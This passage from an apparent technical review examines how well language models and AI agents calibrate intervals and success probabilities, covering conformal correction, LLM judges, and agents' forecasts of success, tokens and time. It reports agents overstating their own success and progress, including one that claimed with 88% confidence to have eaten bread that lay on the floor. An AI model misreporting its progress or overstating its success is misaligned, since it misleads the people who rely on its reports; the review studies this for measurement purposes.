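| 99% | 321.9 → 122.2 | 237.6 → 109.0 | 318.6 → 125.3 | 59% |

The paper's abstract reports a 54% reduction, which matches the result for GPT-4o-mini alone at the 99% level. At all three levels, GPT-4o-mini's corrected intervals also scored better than those built from its token probabilities.

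The 25% reduction in score on FermiEval could come from intervals that were too narrow or in the wrong place, since widening to 90% coverage lowers Anna's score by 34%, from 12.5 to 8.3, and Boris's by 31%. Correcting each end separately would be more informative, because the two corrections would differ in size if the models tended to guess too high or too low. Epstein and colleagues report only the symmetric correction, though their 500 questions are enough to calculate both kinds, even at the 99% level.

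The method also widens every interval by the same number of powers of ten. At the 99% level, that number is the 496th of the 500 sorted scores, so a few very bad misses determine how much every interval widens, including the one for the force on a tennis ball. This restores coverage, but an interval's width is no better a guide to how hard the question is.

Hobor and colleagues corrected each combination of model, reasoning effort and subject separately, fitting the correction on 30% of the answers and testing it on the rest. Coverage rose from at most 44% to near 95% for most combinations. The corrected intervals were typically four to ten times as wide as the originals. The paper says two to five times, because q was typically between 2 and 5. But the errors were divided by the full width of the original interval, and the new interval extends q of those widths on each side of the estimate,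 so it is 2q times as wide. A widening of four to ten times also fits the raw coverage better, since going from 20% to 95% coverage takes a widening of nearly eight times if errors are normal and unbiased.

These corrections rest on very few questions. Each subject had 100, so at most 30 were available for learning q. With 19 to 38 questions, a 95% interval always uses the largest score, so a single answer set the width for a whole subject. Even with 30 questions, about one group in ten should end up with coverage below 93%. Hobor and colleagues flag groups with fewer than 15 questions as too small, but the 95% guarantee needs at least 19. In the most extreme case, DeepSeek's reasoning model at low effort gave no valid answer to 89% of the questions, which left about three per subject for calibration.

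The correction also leaves the models' low estimates of health statistics unchanged. With a q of 3, an estimate of 18% with a range of 14% to 22% becomes a range of −6% to 42%, still centred on 18%. Using signed errors and a separate q for each end would raise the centre. But for 95% intervals, this would need at least 39 past questions per subject, more than Hobor and colleagues set aside.

### Intervals for models that act as judges

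Developers often use language models as judges to grade text, and the grades can differ a good deal from those of human raters. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, built intervals meant to contain the human rating 90% of the time. They trained statistical models to predict the human rating from the scores that the judge assigned internally to the possible ratings, 1 to 5, when it wrote its grade. They didn't ask the judge for a range. They applied nine conformal methods to three judges and averaged the results over 30 random splits of the data.

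For summaries, most of the methods came close to 90% coverage, but the intervals for coherence were 2.1 to 2.9 points wide on a scale from 1 to 5. On reasoning problems, the method of Romano and colleagues covered more than 95% of the human ratings with GPT-4o mini as the judge, but its intervals were 3.0 to 3.8 points wide and ruled out little of the scale. Coverage alone doesn't show this, because an interval from 1 to 5 always contains the rating.

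Several other methods gave narrower intervals on the reasoning problems, but their coverage fell well short of 90%. One covered only 69–79% with GPT-4o mini. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the small datasets, of about 200 examples each, led to poor calibration. Small samples can't be the whole explanation, because the conformal guarantee holds on average for samples of any size. Some of the methods, as implemented, probably didn't meet the guarantee's conditions. For example, using the same human ratings to fit a model and to measure its errors would break the guarantee.

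Rounding the intervals to possible ratings, which Sheng and colleagues call boundary adjustment, recovered much of the shortfall. Suppose raters can give only whole numbers and the interval is 2.2 to 3.9. Raising the lower bound to 3 would exclude no ratings, because none lie between 2.2 and 3. Raising the upper bound to 4 would add a rating that was just outside the interval. Rounding can therefore add ratings but never remove them. In one case, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, it raised coverage from 86% to 96% while the average width stayed at 1.91. It works because ratings come in steps, so it offers little for questions about prices or populations.

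Sheng and colleagues also used the midpoint of the interval as a grade. For the fluency of summaries, GPT-4o mini's own grades differed from the human ratings by 1.98 points on average, while the midpoints differed by only 0.49. The midpoints' rank correlation with the human ratings was only a little higher, at 0.33 against 0.22, so most of the gain must come from removing an error in level or scale that the grades shared. The statistical model, which had learned from human ratings how the judge's grades relate to them, was mainly responsible for the gain, since widening an interval symmetrically doesn't move its midpoint.

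Telling the judge about the interval worked less well. When its grade fell outside the interval, it often kept that grade, apparently because it could answer only in whole numbers and treated a full point as too large a change. Once Sheng and colleagues allowed intermediate grades, it often moved only to the nearest bound, for example from 4 to 4.33, the interval's lower bound.

In *Robust Conformal Consensus*, Liu (2026) combined the intervals of the same three judges, which might be expected to help with errors that differ between them. The method took a weighted average of their bounds and then applied a symmetric correction learned from a further 10% of the data. That correction should bring coverage to at least 90%, whatever the quality of the earlier intervals. On one set of reasoning problems, however, the combined intervals covered 74.0%, practically the same as the plain average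 of the three judges' own coverage, 74.1%. Liu reads this as greater stability because one judge alone had covered 72.7%, but an average is never below its lowest member. The result suggests that the final correction had little or no effect.

### Right on average, wrong for each kind of question

The conformal guarantee applies to coverage averaged over the whole mixture of questions. Suppose that errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 on the easy half of the questions and 3 on the hard half. If a model gives the same width for both, correcting its intervals to 90% coverage makes the half-width about 3.85. The intervals then contain nearly all the answers to the easy questions but only 80% of the answers to the hard ones, so a user who asks mostly hard questions gets coverage close to 80%.

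Biases can cancel in the same way. Suppose the nine questions in the earlier example were about health, and the model also gave the interval 40 to 60 for nine questions about salaries, whose true answers were the mirror image of the health ones: 45, 42, 37, 34, 32, 30, 29, 26 and 21. The health estimates are too low by 17 on average, and the salary estimates are too high by 17. If the developer pools the eighteen questions, even separate correction can't move the centre of the interval.

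| Correction | Interval for health | Interval for salaries | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, pooled | 26 to 74 | 26 to 74 | 48 |
| Each end separately, pooled | 21 to 79 | 21 to 79 | 58 |
| Each end separately, by subject | 55 to 79 | 21 to 45 | 24 |

Separate correction removes a shared bias only if the developer has put the questions that share it into the same group. In the pooled record the model looks like Clara, and the interval is more than twice as wide as necessary for anyone who can tell the two subjects apart. The drawback of grouping is that each group needs its own record of past answers, at least as large as the minimum in the table.

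Ordinary prediction methods have the same weakness. Allen and colleagues tested eight ways of producing 90% intervals, seven of them conformal, on three public datasets. All eight had roughly the right coverage overall, but none was well calibrated once the researchers took into account which interval the method had given. On the smallest dataset, from a study of schools in Tennessee, most methods had worse interval scores than a single interval used for everybody and chosen with hindsight from the outcomes. Detecting such faults also takes data, and Allen and colleagues recommend at least 500 forecasts for their test.

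No method can guarantee coverage for every individual question without strong assumptions. A new question usually has a combination of features that never occurred in the record, so the record can't limit how large the error might be, and an interval guaranteed for that question would have to be uselessly wide. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PICPIs*, therefore group questions by their predictions. For yes-or-no events, they look for ranges of predicted probability that contain the actual frequency. For example, 60% to 80% would be a candidate if a model's forecasts in that range came true 71% of the time.

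This suits Hobor and colleagues' health questions better than grouping by the true value, which nobody knows in advance. But Yang and colleagues' guarantee applies to the average outcome in a group rather than to each outcome, and it needs a lot of data. The strict version of their method requires the observed frequency to lie well inside the range. If the ranges are multiples of ten percentage points and the developer wants 90% assurance that all of them are valid, the frequency must be about 17 points from each end of the range with 1,000 forecasts in that range, or 5 points with 10,000.

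### When the task or the model changes

A correction learned from one set of questions is not guaranteed to work on another, because the new questions are not exchangeable with the old ones. The guarantee is also lost when a developer changes the model or the prompt, since the wording of a prompt can alter both the width and the centre of the intervals.

The separate correction, which removes bias, is also the more dangerous one to keep using when the model changes. Suppose a new model no longer has the bias of 17 and gives 57 to 77 where the old one gave 40 to 60. The old symmetric correction widens this to 43 to 91, which is wider than necessary but contains all nine truths from the example. The old separate correction raises the lower bound by 15 and the upper by 19, giving 72 to 96, which contains only two of the nine. Such a change in bias is quite possible in practice, since the models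 in Hobor's and Renda's studies erred in opposite directions on Americans' health.

When true answers keep arriving, the developer can keep updating the correction. *CP-LLM* applies this to time series that language models forecast without further training. It builds intervals from sampled forecasts and accounts for how much those forecasts change with the temperature setting and the way the numbers are written out. It then uses the correction of Romano and colleagues if the series is fairly stable, or adaptive conformal inference if the data shift over time. The adaptive method aims for wider intervals after each miss and slightly narrower ones after each hit. On five datasets and with four models, *CP-LLM* brought coverage much closer to the nominal level, with intervals of competitive width. The adaptive method depends on learning each outcome soon after the forecast, so it suits daily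 sales better than questions that take a year to resolve.

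## How far agents overestimate their own success

Developers can ask an AI agent how likely it is to complete a task. Each attempt either succeeds or fails, so the answer is a single probability, such as 80%, and has no width to check, unlike an interval for a price or a population. Asking for a 90% interval on the outcome wouldn't help. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the only interval that allows for both runs from 0 to 1, and it would always contain the outcome.

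Bias in these probabilities can be measured only over many tasks. It is the average stated probability minus the agent's success rate. An agent that states 80% on average and completes 50 of 100 tasks has a bias of +30 percentage points. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large, since the standard error of a success rate near 50% is about 5 points with 100 independent tasks.

An interval makes sense for a success rate, and it can convey information that a single probability can't. An agent might state 80% because it expects four out of five attempts at a task to work, in which case its interval for the success rate should be narrow. Or it might be 80% sure that it knows the right method, so that nearly all attempts will succeed if it does and nearly all will fail if it doesn't. Its interval should then run from near 0% to near 100%.

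To test such an interval, a researcher needs a set of tasks or repeated attempts at one task. Measuring coverage takes many intervals, each with its own record of attempts. More attempts can't replace more tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that repeated attempts can determine the average success rate on a benchmark's own tasks to any desired precision, but they leave uncertainty about tasks outside it.

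### Bias and discrimination

An agent can overestimate its success and still recognise which tasks are harder. Researchers call this ability discrimination and usually measure it with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the probability that the agent gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen task it completed than to a randomly chosen task it failed, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

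An agent that completes 22% of its tasks and states a 22% chance of success every time has no bias, but its AUROC is 0.5. This is why Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, warns that good calibration scores alone don't show discrimination. An agent with the same success rate that states 99% for the tasks it completes and 98% for those it fails has an AUROC of 1, but its bias is +76 points.

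Agents' confidence also distinguishes between tasks better than between attempts at the same task. Hathidara tested a small agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B, on household tasks in a text-based simulation, where it succeeded about 20% of the time. In one check, its stated confidence before any feedback was exactly 50% on all 64 tasks. Its average confidence over the first three steps ranked whole tasks fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.83, but the AUROC was only 0.61 for successful versus failed attempts at the same task.

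### Estimates made before starting

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from three families to predict whether they would solve each of 1,140 short Python problems, and separately had them attempt the problems. They switched off the models' hidden reasoning so that a model could not solve a problem before making its prediction. Every model overestimated its success rate, even though the models were warned that a failure would have serious consequences.

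Among the Claude models, the overestimate shrank steadily as general capability rose, and discrimination tended to improve. The GPT and Llama models showed neither trend, although several ranked the problems better than most Claude models.

These probabilities also match what the models choose to do. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming jobs in a row, chosen so that the model could do half of them. A success earned the model a dollar, and a failure lost it a dollar. The models mostly accepted a job when their stated probability of success was above a consistent threshold. But their average estimates stayed above 50% throughout, even though they learned the result of every job they took, and several models accepted too many jobs.

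*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) measured success rates more precisely by having each of three models attempt each task 32 times. The models typed commands into a terminal to do tasks such as configuring a system or repairing code. Before attempting a task, the model saw only the task description and estimated its probability of success five times, and the researchers averaged the five estimates. One model was GLM-5.2, a large model from Zhipu, and the other two have nine billion parameters each and can run on a personal device.

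| Model | TBLite: success rate | TBLite: overestimate | Terminal-Bench 2.1: success rate | Terminal-Bench 2.1: overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

Success rates were 11 to 24 points lower on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the harder benchmark. The models lowered their estimates by nearly as much, so their overestimates grew by only 2 or 3 points. The bias in this study depended mainly on the model and hardly on the benchmark, so it resembles Boris's constant error.

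Errors on single tasks can be much larger than the averages. Qwen3.5-9B stated an 88% chance of success on a task that it then failed in all 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 also stated 88% and succeeded 26 times. After 32 failures, Qwen's true success rate on that task is very probably below 10%. An interval that included both 88% and the true rate would have been so wide that it ruled out very little.

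Bias can depend more strongly on difficulty when questions range from very hard to very easy. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time, but they were underconfident on the easier question sets. When an answer only had to be within 20 years of the truth, they stated 80.5% confidence and were right 92% of the time. Moore and Healy described the same reversal in people's estimates of their own quiz scores. The agent studies have mostly used tasks that the models often fail, so it is unclear whether agents would underestimate their success on easy tasks.

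### Estimates during and after the work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had one copy of a model attempt 100 software tasks from SWE-bench Pro and another copy estimate the probability of success before, during and after each attempt. Solutions to these tasks change about a hundred lines of code on average. Before the attempt, the estimating copy could read the existing code but not run it. During the attempt, it read the record of the work at three points, and afterwards it reviewed the finished code change (the patch). The table shows the average estimates.

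| Model | Success rate | Before | 25% of the way | 50% | 75% | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

After reviewing its patches, Gemini put its chance of success at 77%, the figure highlighted in the abstract, but its actual success rate was 22%. It had overestimated even more beforehand, when it was almost certain of success on nearly every task.

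Even for one model on one set of tasks, the bias depended heavily on when the model gave its estimate. Claude's went from +37 points before the attempt to −10 three quarters of the way through, and back to +34 after it. The lower estimates in the middle didn't come from better knowledge of the outcome, because Claude's average confidence fell by 46 points in runs that succeeded and by 38 in runs that failed.

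In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini each overestimated the success of both their own patches and the other's, so favouring their own work doesn't fully explain the overestimates. GPT put the probability of success at 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini put it at 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's.

Estimates made beforehand tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished patch, although the reviewer had more information. The AUROC was 0.62 before and 0.58 after for GPT, 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude, and 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand, citing the risk of not knowing an exact Chromium setting. After seeing a patch that looked sound, the reviewer raised the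 estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

The evidence for this tendency is weak. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC of Claude's estimates made beforehand runs from 0.49 to 0.78. Even if the timing made no difference, three independent comparisons would all show a difference in the same direction one time in four.

Barkan and colleagues also tested how well models estimate their chances of success during longer tasks. Five OpenAI and five Claude models attempted 499 problems from SWE-bench Verified, another software benchmark, and stated their probability of success after every tool call, such as running a command. All ten overestimated their success. The trends within each family differed from those on the short Python problems.

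| | Claude | OpenAI | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short problems: overestimate in more capable models | Smaller | No trend | No trend |
| Short problems: discrimination in more capable models | Better | No trend | No trend |
| Longer tasks: overestimate as work proceeds | Grows for all Sonnet models | Shrinks much only for GPT-4o | Not tested |
| Longer tasks: discrimination as work proceeds | Sonnet models improve, then fall below their starting level | Improves, except for GPT-5.1 with reasoning | Not tested |

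The Sonnet models quickly became more confident on tasks they would complete, so their confidence ranked successes above failures more reliably. They then slowly became more confident on tasks they would fail, which undid the improvement. GPT-4o was the weakest model in the test, and models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others.

Claude's estimates therefore rose during the work in one study and fell in the other. The studies used different Claude models and tasks, but how the researchers asked for the estimates may also matter. Barkan's agents judged their own work as they did it. In Kaddour's study, a separate copy made the estimates after reading unfinished work that was not its own, and the researchers had asked it to look for signs of confusion.

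Newer models show both patterns, depending on what they estimate. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 100 tasks in a simulated home, such as finding and eating bread. Before each task, a model predicted which of the task's requirements it would meet. In each round, it updated that forecast and reported which requirements it had met so far. The researchers sometimes made an action fail or an object drop to test whether the models noticed setbacks.

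The forecasts of the final outcome started near complete success and fell towards the truth, but were still too high at the end. The reports of current progress became less accurate, and late in the tasks they overstated the share of requirements met by 11 to 22 points. Early in a task, a model can report that it has completed nothing and usually be right, but later it has to check which steps worked and whether earlier results still hold. In one run, a piece of bread fell from the agent's hand and was visible on the floor, but the model inferred from the empty hand that the agent had eaten it and reported progress with 88% confidence.

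Errors about progress also affected the forecasts. When a model wrongly reported progress and changed its forecast in the same round, the share of requirements it expected to meet rose by 31 points on average, and the forecast's accuracy fell by 27 points. Usually, though, the models repeated their previous forecast (87.5% of the time), and about nine in ten of those forecasts predicted complete success.

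Despite this bias, the models' confidence distinguished correct forecasts from incorrect ones reasonably well. For forecasts made before the models started a task, the AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.87, well above the figures for SWE-bench Pro. Part of the difference may be that these tasks varied widely in difficulty, from waving a hand to completing several goals in order, which makes them easier to rank than uniformly hard software problems.

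Combining estimates from all stages can hide such changes. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, found overconfidence late in agents' runs that didn't show up when they pooled estimates from the whole run. They also showed that correct probabilities for each step don't determine the probability that the run succeeds. Suppose a task requires ten steps, each of which succeeds 95% of the time. If the failures are independent, about 60% of runs succeed, but if all the failures occur in the same runs, 95% do.

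### How much of the error is bias

The Brier score measures the total error in stated probabilities as the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better. As with Boris's temperatures, the square of the average error, or bias, is one part of this total, so subtracting an agent's bias from all its estimates would lower its score by that amount. For comparison, an agent that states its true success rate s for every task scores s × (1 − s) without distinguishing between tasks.

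Kaddour's and Suvarna's studies both report enough data to do this calculation for estimates made before the attempt. The results for the last three models in the table come from the easier terminal benchmark.

| Model | Bias | Brier score | Score with the bias removed | Score from always stating the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | +35 points | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +77 points | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
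| Claude Opus 4.5 | +37 points | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| GLM-5.2 | +13 points | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Tmax-9B | +22 points | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +38 points | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

These agents did worse than the constant forecast almost entirely because of bias. With the bias removed, their estimates score about as well as always predicting the overall success rate. Any information the estimates contain about task difficulty is therefore weak or badly scaled. Estimates that rank tasks correctly can still score poorly if they vary too much from task to task.

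The reviews of finished patches did worse on this measure. With the bias removed, their scores would be 0.25 for GPT, 0.35 for Gemini and 0.24 for Claude, all above the constant forecast's score. The reviewers raised or lowered their estimates a good deal after seeing a patch, but these changes mostly didn't match whether the patch worked.

### The missing test of intervals

No published study seems to have asked agents for an interval on their own success rate. Any claim that such intervals would be too narrow or in the wrong place is therefore inferred from the intervals models give for other quantities and from the bias in the single probabilities agents give for their own success.

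Several studies come close. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) asked models to read a set of questions and state how many they could answer correctly, from 0 to 10. Moore and Healy recommend this design, but the models gave only one number, with no range. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), models predicted benchmark scores and gave each prediction a single confidence rating. Higher ratings tended to go with smaller errors. In *SeekerGym* (2026), agents searching for information estimated what share of the relevant passages they had found. The researchers then added an interval by conformal correction, so its width reflected past errors rather than the agent's own uncertainty.

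The closest study is *Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks* (Hsu, Braylan and colleagues, 2025). In it, Llama 3.2 11B, a small model, wrote summaries, translations, code and other texts. After being shown 4 to 16 scored examples, it predicted the quality score of each text and gave a 95% interval. The intervals contained only about 44% of the true scores.

Their results suggest that the location of the intervals was a problem as well as their width. For most of the quality measures, the predicted scores barely correlated with the true ones. On the fluency of summaries, the true scores varied so little that a simple statistical model predicted them with a typical error of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama's predictions were typically off by more than 0.3, so many of its intervals must have been centred far from the true scores. Still, these intervals are for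 the quality of one finished text, and those for an agent's success rate over many attempts may behave differently.

The terminal tasks could be used to test intervals directly. Before starting, the agent could give a 90% interval for the number of successes in 32 attempts at each task, and the researchers could count how many of the 100 intervals contained the actual number. They could also check whether the actual numbers that fell outside the intervals were mostly too low, as the bias in single probabilities suggests. The intervals would have to allow for chance as well as for the agent's uncertainty about its success rate. Even an agent that knew it had exactly a 50% chance of success on each attempt would need a range from 11 to 21 successes.

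## Agents' intervals for remaining cost and running time

An interval can be useful for forecasting how many tokens or minutes a task will take, but not whether an agent will succeed at it. Researchers have asked agents to forecast their token use and running time. The intervals are wrong in both width and location, and agents mostly underestimate the tokens and overestimate the minutes.

### Asking again at every turn

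In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five models on four kinds of task. They let an agent work without a budget and recorded the cost of each turn (one round of reasoning and action). Then they replayed the recording and, after every turn but the last, showed the same model the run so far, the amount used and a limit for the whole task. They asked it either to give a lower and an upper bound on the remaining cost or to declare that the task could no longer succeed within the limit. Because they used a recording, the cost of making the estimates didn't count toward the cost of the task.

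Suppose a run takes five turns and uses 300, 250, 400, 200 and 350 tokens. After the second turn, it has 950 tokens still to use. If the model predicts a range of 800 to 1,100 at that point, the prediction is a hit, while a range of 600 to 900 is a miss on the optimistic side because the run uses more tokens than the model allowed for.

Agents estimated cost in tokens in three of the environments: Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets; Search-R1, which requires searching for answers to questions; and SWE-bench, the software benchmark. In the fourth, Warehouse, the agent ran a simulated electronics distributor and estimated dollars, weeks and storage space. A business has no natural point of success, so the researchers gave each recorded run a cash target and resource limits, chosen so that half the runs met them.

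The paper describes asking for an interval "with confidence", but its prompts specify no confidence level. The instruction is to give a range "as tight as possible while still covering the true remaining token budget". The hit rates therefore can't be compared with a nominal level, and a model might give narrow ranges because it is following the instruction. In Qin and Andriushchenko's tests of news forecasts, coverage fell by about 7 points when the 90% level was left out of the prompt.

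Lin and colleagues also count hits only on runs that succeeded. A run that goes over the token limit counts as a failure, so this leaves out the runs that used the most tokens, and probably some of the worst underestimates.

### Low hit rates and optimistic misses

| Model | SWE-bench | Search-R1 | Sokoban | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30% | 23% | 46% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 37% | 45% | 17% |
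| GPT-5.2 Instant | 44% | 21% | 36% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23% | 21% | 9% | 50% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7% | 0% | 11% | 17% |

No model was best everywhere, and some of the differences may be due to chance. On Search-R1, for example, the Claude models usually finished within two turns, so 128 runs gave only about a hundred estimates per model, even before the researchers excluded failed runs.

When an interval missed, the true cost was more often above it than below it. Lin and colleagues report this for all twenty combinations of model and environment, though in one chart caption they limit it to most models. If misses were equally likely on either side and the combinations were independent, all twenty would lean this way about once in a million trials. The combinations share models and tasks, so the real odds are less extreme. A shared bias is still the natural explanation, but the count alone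 doesn't show how large it is.

Part of the bias may come from failed runs, which the count of optimistic misses appears to include. A model that expects to succeed will estimate the cost of succeeding, but a failing agent may keep using tokens until it reaches the limit. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that models generally used more tokens on software problems that all of them failed than on those that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi K2. To that extent, models underestimate cost because they overestimate their chance of success. On failed runs in *BAGEN*, the models still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

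The agents occasionally declared a task impossible, and these declarations were still useful. Stopping each run at the first one would have saved 28–64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings were large in Warehouse and close to zero for most models on Search-R1, where runs are short.

To explain the hit rates, Lin and colleagues correlated them with the bias of the interval's midpoint (about −0.67) and with whether the interval was wide enough (about 0.62). Combinations with more hits tended to have less biased midpoints and more adequate widths.

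These correlations can't establish which error matters more. With twenty data points, their 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from about −0.86 to −0.32 and from 0.24 to 0.83. Arithmetic also guarantees some correlation, because an interval contains the true value exactly when its midpoint is within half the interval's width of that value. And comparing averages across combinations doesn't show whether removing a particular model's average error would eliminate its misses, which would take the counterfactual repair described at the start.

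In Warehouse, at least, the researchers compared the midpoints of the models' intervals with a simple estimate, which assumed that the average amount used per turn so far would continue to the end. The midpoints were usually closer to the truth for storage space, especially early on, but for money the simple estimate was often as good or better.

### Token forecasts with a stated 90% level

In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) did specify a level by asking agents for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of their own token use. They compared the resulting 90% intervals with those of a statistical model trained on recordings of other tasks and adjusted by symmetric conformal correction. The table shows the results for a set of tasks that agents had repeated many times.

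| | Coverage | Average width | Interval score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, before starting | 53% | 354,000 | 3,335,000 |
| Statistical model, before starting | 82% | 753,000 | 1,548,000 |
| Agent, remaining tokens during the run | 77% | 232,000 | 942,000 |
| Statistical model, remaining tokens during the run | 91% | 379,000 | 574,000 |

The penalties for the intervals that agents gave before starting imply that their average miss was about 315,000 tokens beyond the nearer bound, nearly the full width of the interval.

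The agents' medians were much better than their intervals. On SWE-bench, GPT-5.4's median forecast before starting was off by an average of 152,000 tokens, compared with 144,000 for the statistical model and 179,000 for a rule that always gave the median of past runs. If GPT-5.4's forecasts had shared a large bias, the statistical model could have learned to avoid it and should have been more accurate by a wider margin, so the intervals here seem to have been mainly too narrow.

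Bai and colleagues found a clearer bias when eight models, most of them older, gave single-number forecasts of the tokens they would need to fix a problem. Each agent could inspect the code before estimating. All eight tended to guess too low, especially for input tokens, and the correlation between forecast and actual use never exceeded 0.39. The prompt included a worked example with an estimate of about 1.27 million tokens. When the researchers removed the example, the two models that still followed the instructions underestimated even more, so the size of the bias depends partly on the prompt.

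### Training a model on wider intervals

A training experiment in *BAGEN* comes closest to testing whether a model that learns to give wider intervals also centres them better. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, to estimate the tokens remaining in simple Sokoban puzzles. They built each target interval around the true number, so a target of ±10% for 400 remaining tokens was 360 to 440. They trained a separate version for each of six target widths and tested each version at three points during training. The table gives the lowest and highest results.

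| Training target | Coverage | Median error of the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11% | 66% |
| ±10% | 20–26% | 45–62% |
| ±30% | 37–40% | 52–54% |
| ±50% | 36–54% | 48–58% |
| ±100 tokens | 47–54% | 43–49% |
| ±500 tokens | 85–90% | 66–68% |
| ±1,000 tokens | 90–97% | 170–183% |

Lin and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, in which wider targets raise coverage but make the intervals less precise. However, the large midpoint errors in the last two rows probably come from how the researchers built the targets, which couldn't have a lower bound below 1 token. If 220 tokens remain, a target of ±1,000 becomes 1 to 1,220, with a midpoint 178% too high, and a target of ±500 becomes 1 to 720, with a midpoint 64% too high. So if about 220 tokens typically remained, a model that reproduced the targets perfectly would still have midpoint errors close to those in the table.

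The four narrower targets give a fairer comparison, since the floor rarely affects them. Coverage roughly doubled from the narrowest of these targets to the widest, while the midpoint error stayed around 50% with no clear trend. Learning to state wider intervals seems to have left the midpoints about where they were. This result comes from one small model on one kind of puzzle, tested on 190 solvable positions.

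Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and gets a reward for good ones, could move the centre of the intervals. An interval that missed the true number got no reward, and one that contained it got a larger reward the narrower it was. When this training started from the version trained on ±30% intervals, the median midpoint error fell from 54% to 28% and coverage rose from 37% to 47%. But when it started from a version trained on ±100-token intervals, the error rose from 43% to 178% and coverage fell from 53% to 13%.

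The paper's abstract gives 47% as the highest coverage that training achieved, but the versions trained on ±500 tokens had already covered 85% or more. Maximizing the reward also doesn't require high coverage. If a model's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 30% of the true amount, the intervals with the highest reward cover only about 55% of outcomes. A developer who wants 90% intervals would need a different reward, such as one based on the interval score.

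The same training worked much better on Search-R1 than on SWE-bench, where coverage was zero. On Search-R1, the median midpoint error was only 9% and coverage was 57%, so those intervals were mainly too narrow. If the errors were normally distributed, doubling the widths would raise coverage to about 90%.

The training also transferred poorly between tasks. Models trained on one task kept only 17–36% of their reward on another, and their intervals covered at most 10.5% of the true values. The median midpoint errors were between 92% and nearly 100%, which is consistent with estimates close to zero. This is probably because the models had learned how many tokens one task usually takes, which helps little on a task of a different size.

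### Forecasts of running time are too long

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three agents how many minutes they would need for each of 222 tasks, ranging from exam questions to automated research. The agents then did the tasks in separate sessions with no time limit, because an agent can adjust its working time to match its forecast. When GPT-6 Astra was asked to work for a given time, its actual time was typically within a factor of 1.18 of the request, and in some runs it sat idle after apparently finishing.

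| Agent | Median forecast | Median actual time | Forecasts that were too long | Average ratio of forecast to actual time | Typical miss, in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 63% | 1.3 | factor of 2.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 66% | 1.4 | factor of 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 83% | 3 | factor of 3.8 |

An average ratio above 1 could mean that an agent overestimates every task by the same factor, or that it gives much the same answer for all tasks and most of them happen to be short. To separate these, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fitted the line

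log(forecast) = α + β × log(actual time) + error

where the slope β measures how strongly the forecasts respond to the length of the task. An agent that always forecast three times the true duration would have a slope of 1. One that always answered "90 minutes" would have a slope of 0. The slopes were 0.89 for Fable and Sol and 1.12 for Astra, so when a task took ten times as long, the fitted forecast was about 8 or 13 times as long. Sol's error was therefore mostly a steady overestimate, like Boris's but in the other direction.

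The slopes were much lower in their earlier study, at 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.19 for GPT-5.5. The agents had to rebuild computer programs from scratch, and both forecast roughly an hour and a half for most of them. Opus looked well calibrated on average, with a mean forecast of 99 minutes against an actual mean of 85, but only because its usual forecast happened to be close to its usual running time. GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes on average and forecast 72. The newer agents may be better at predicting their own running times, but their wider range of tasks would also raise the slope, because an agent needs to know little about its own speed to expect an exam question to take less time than a research project.

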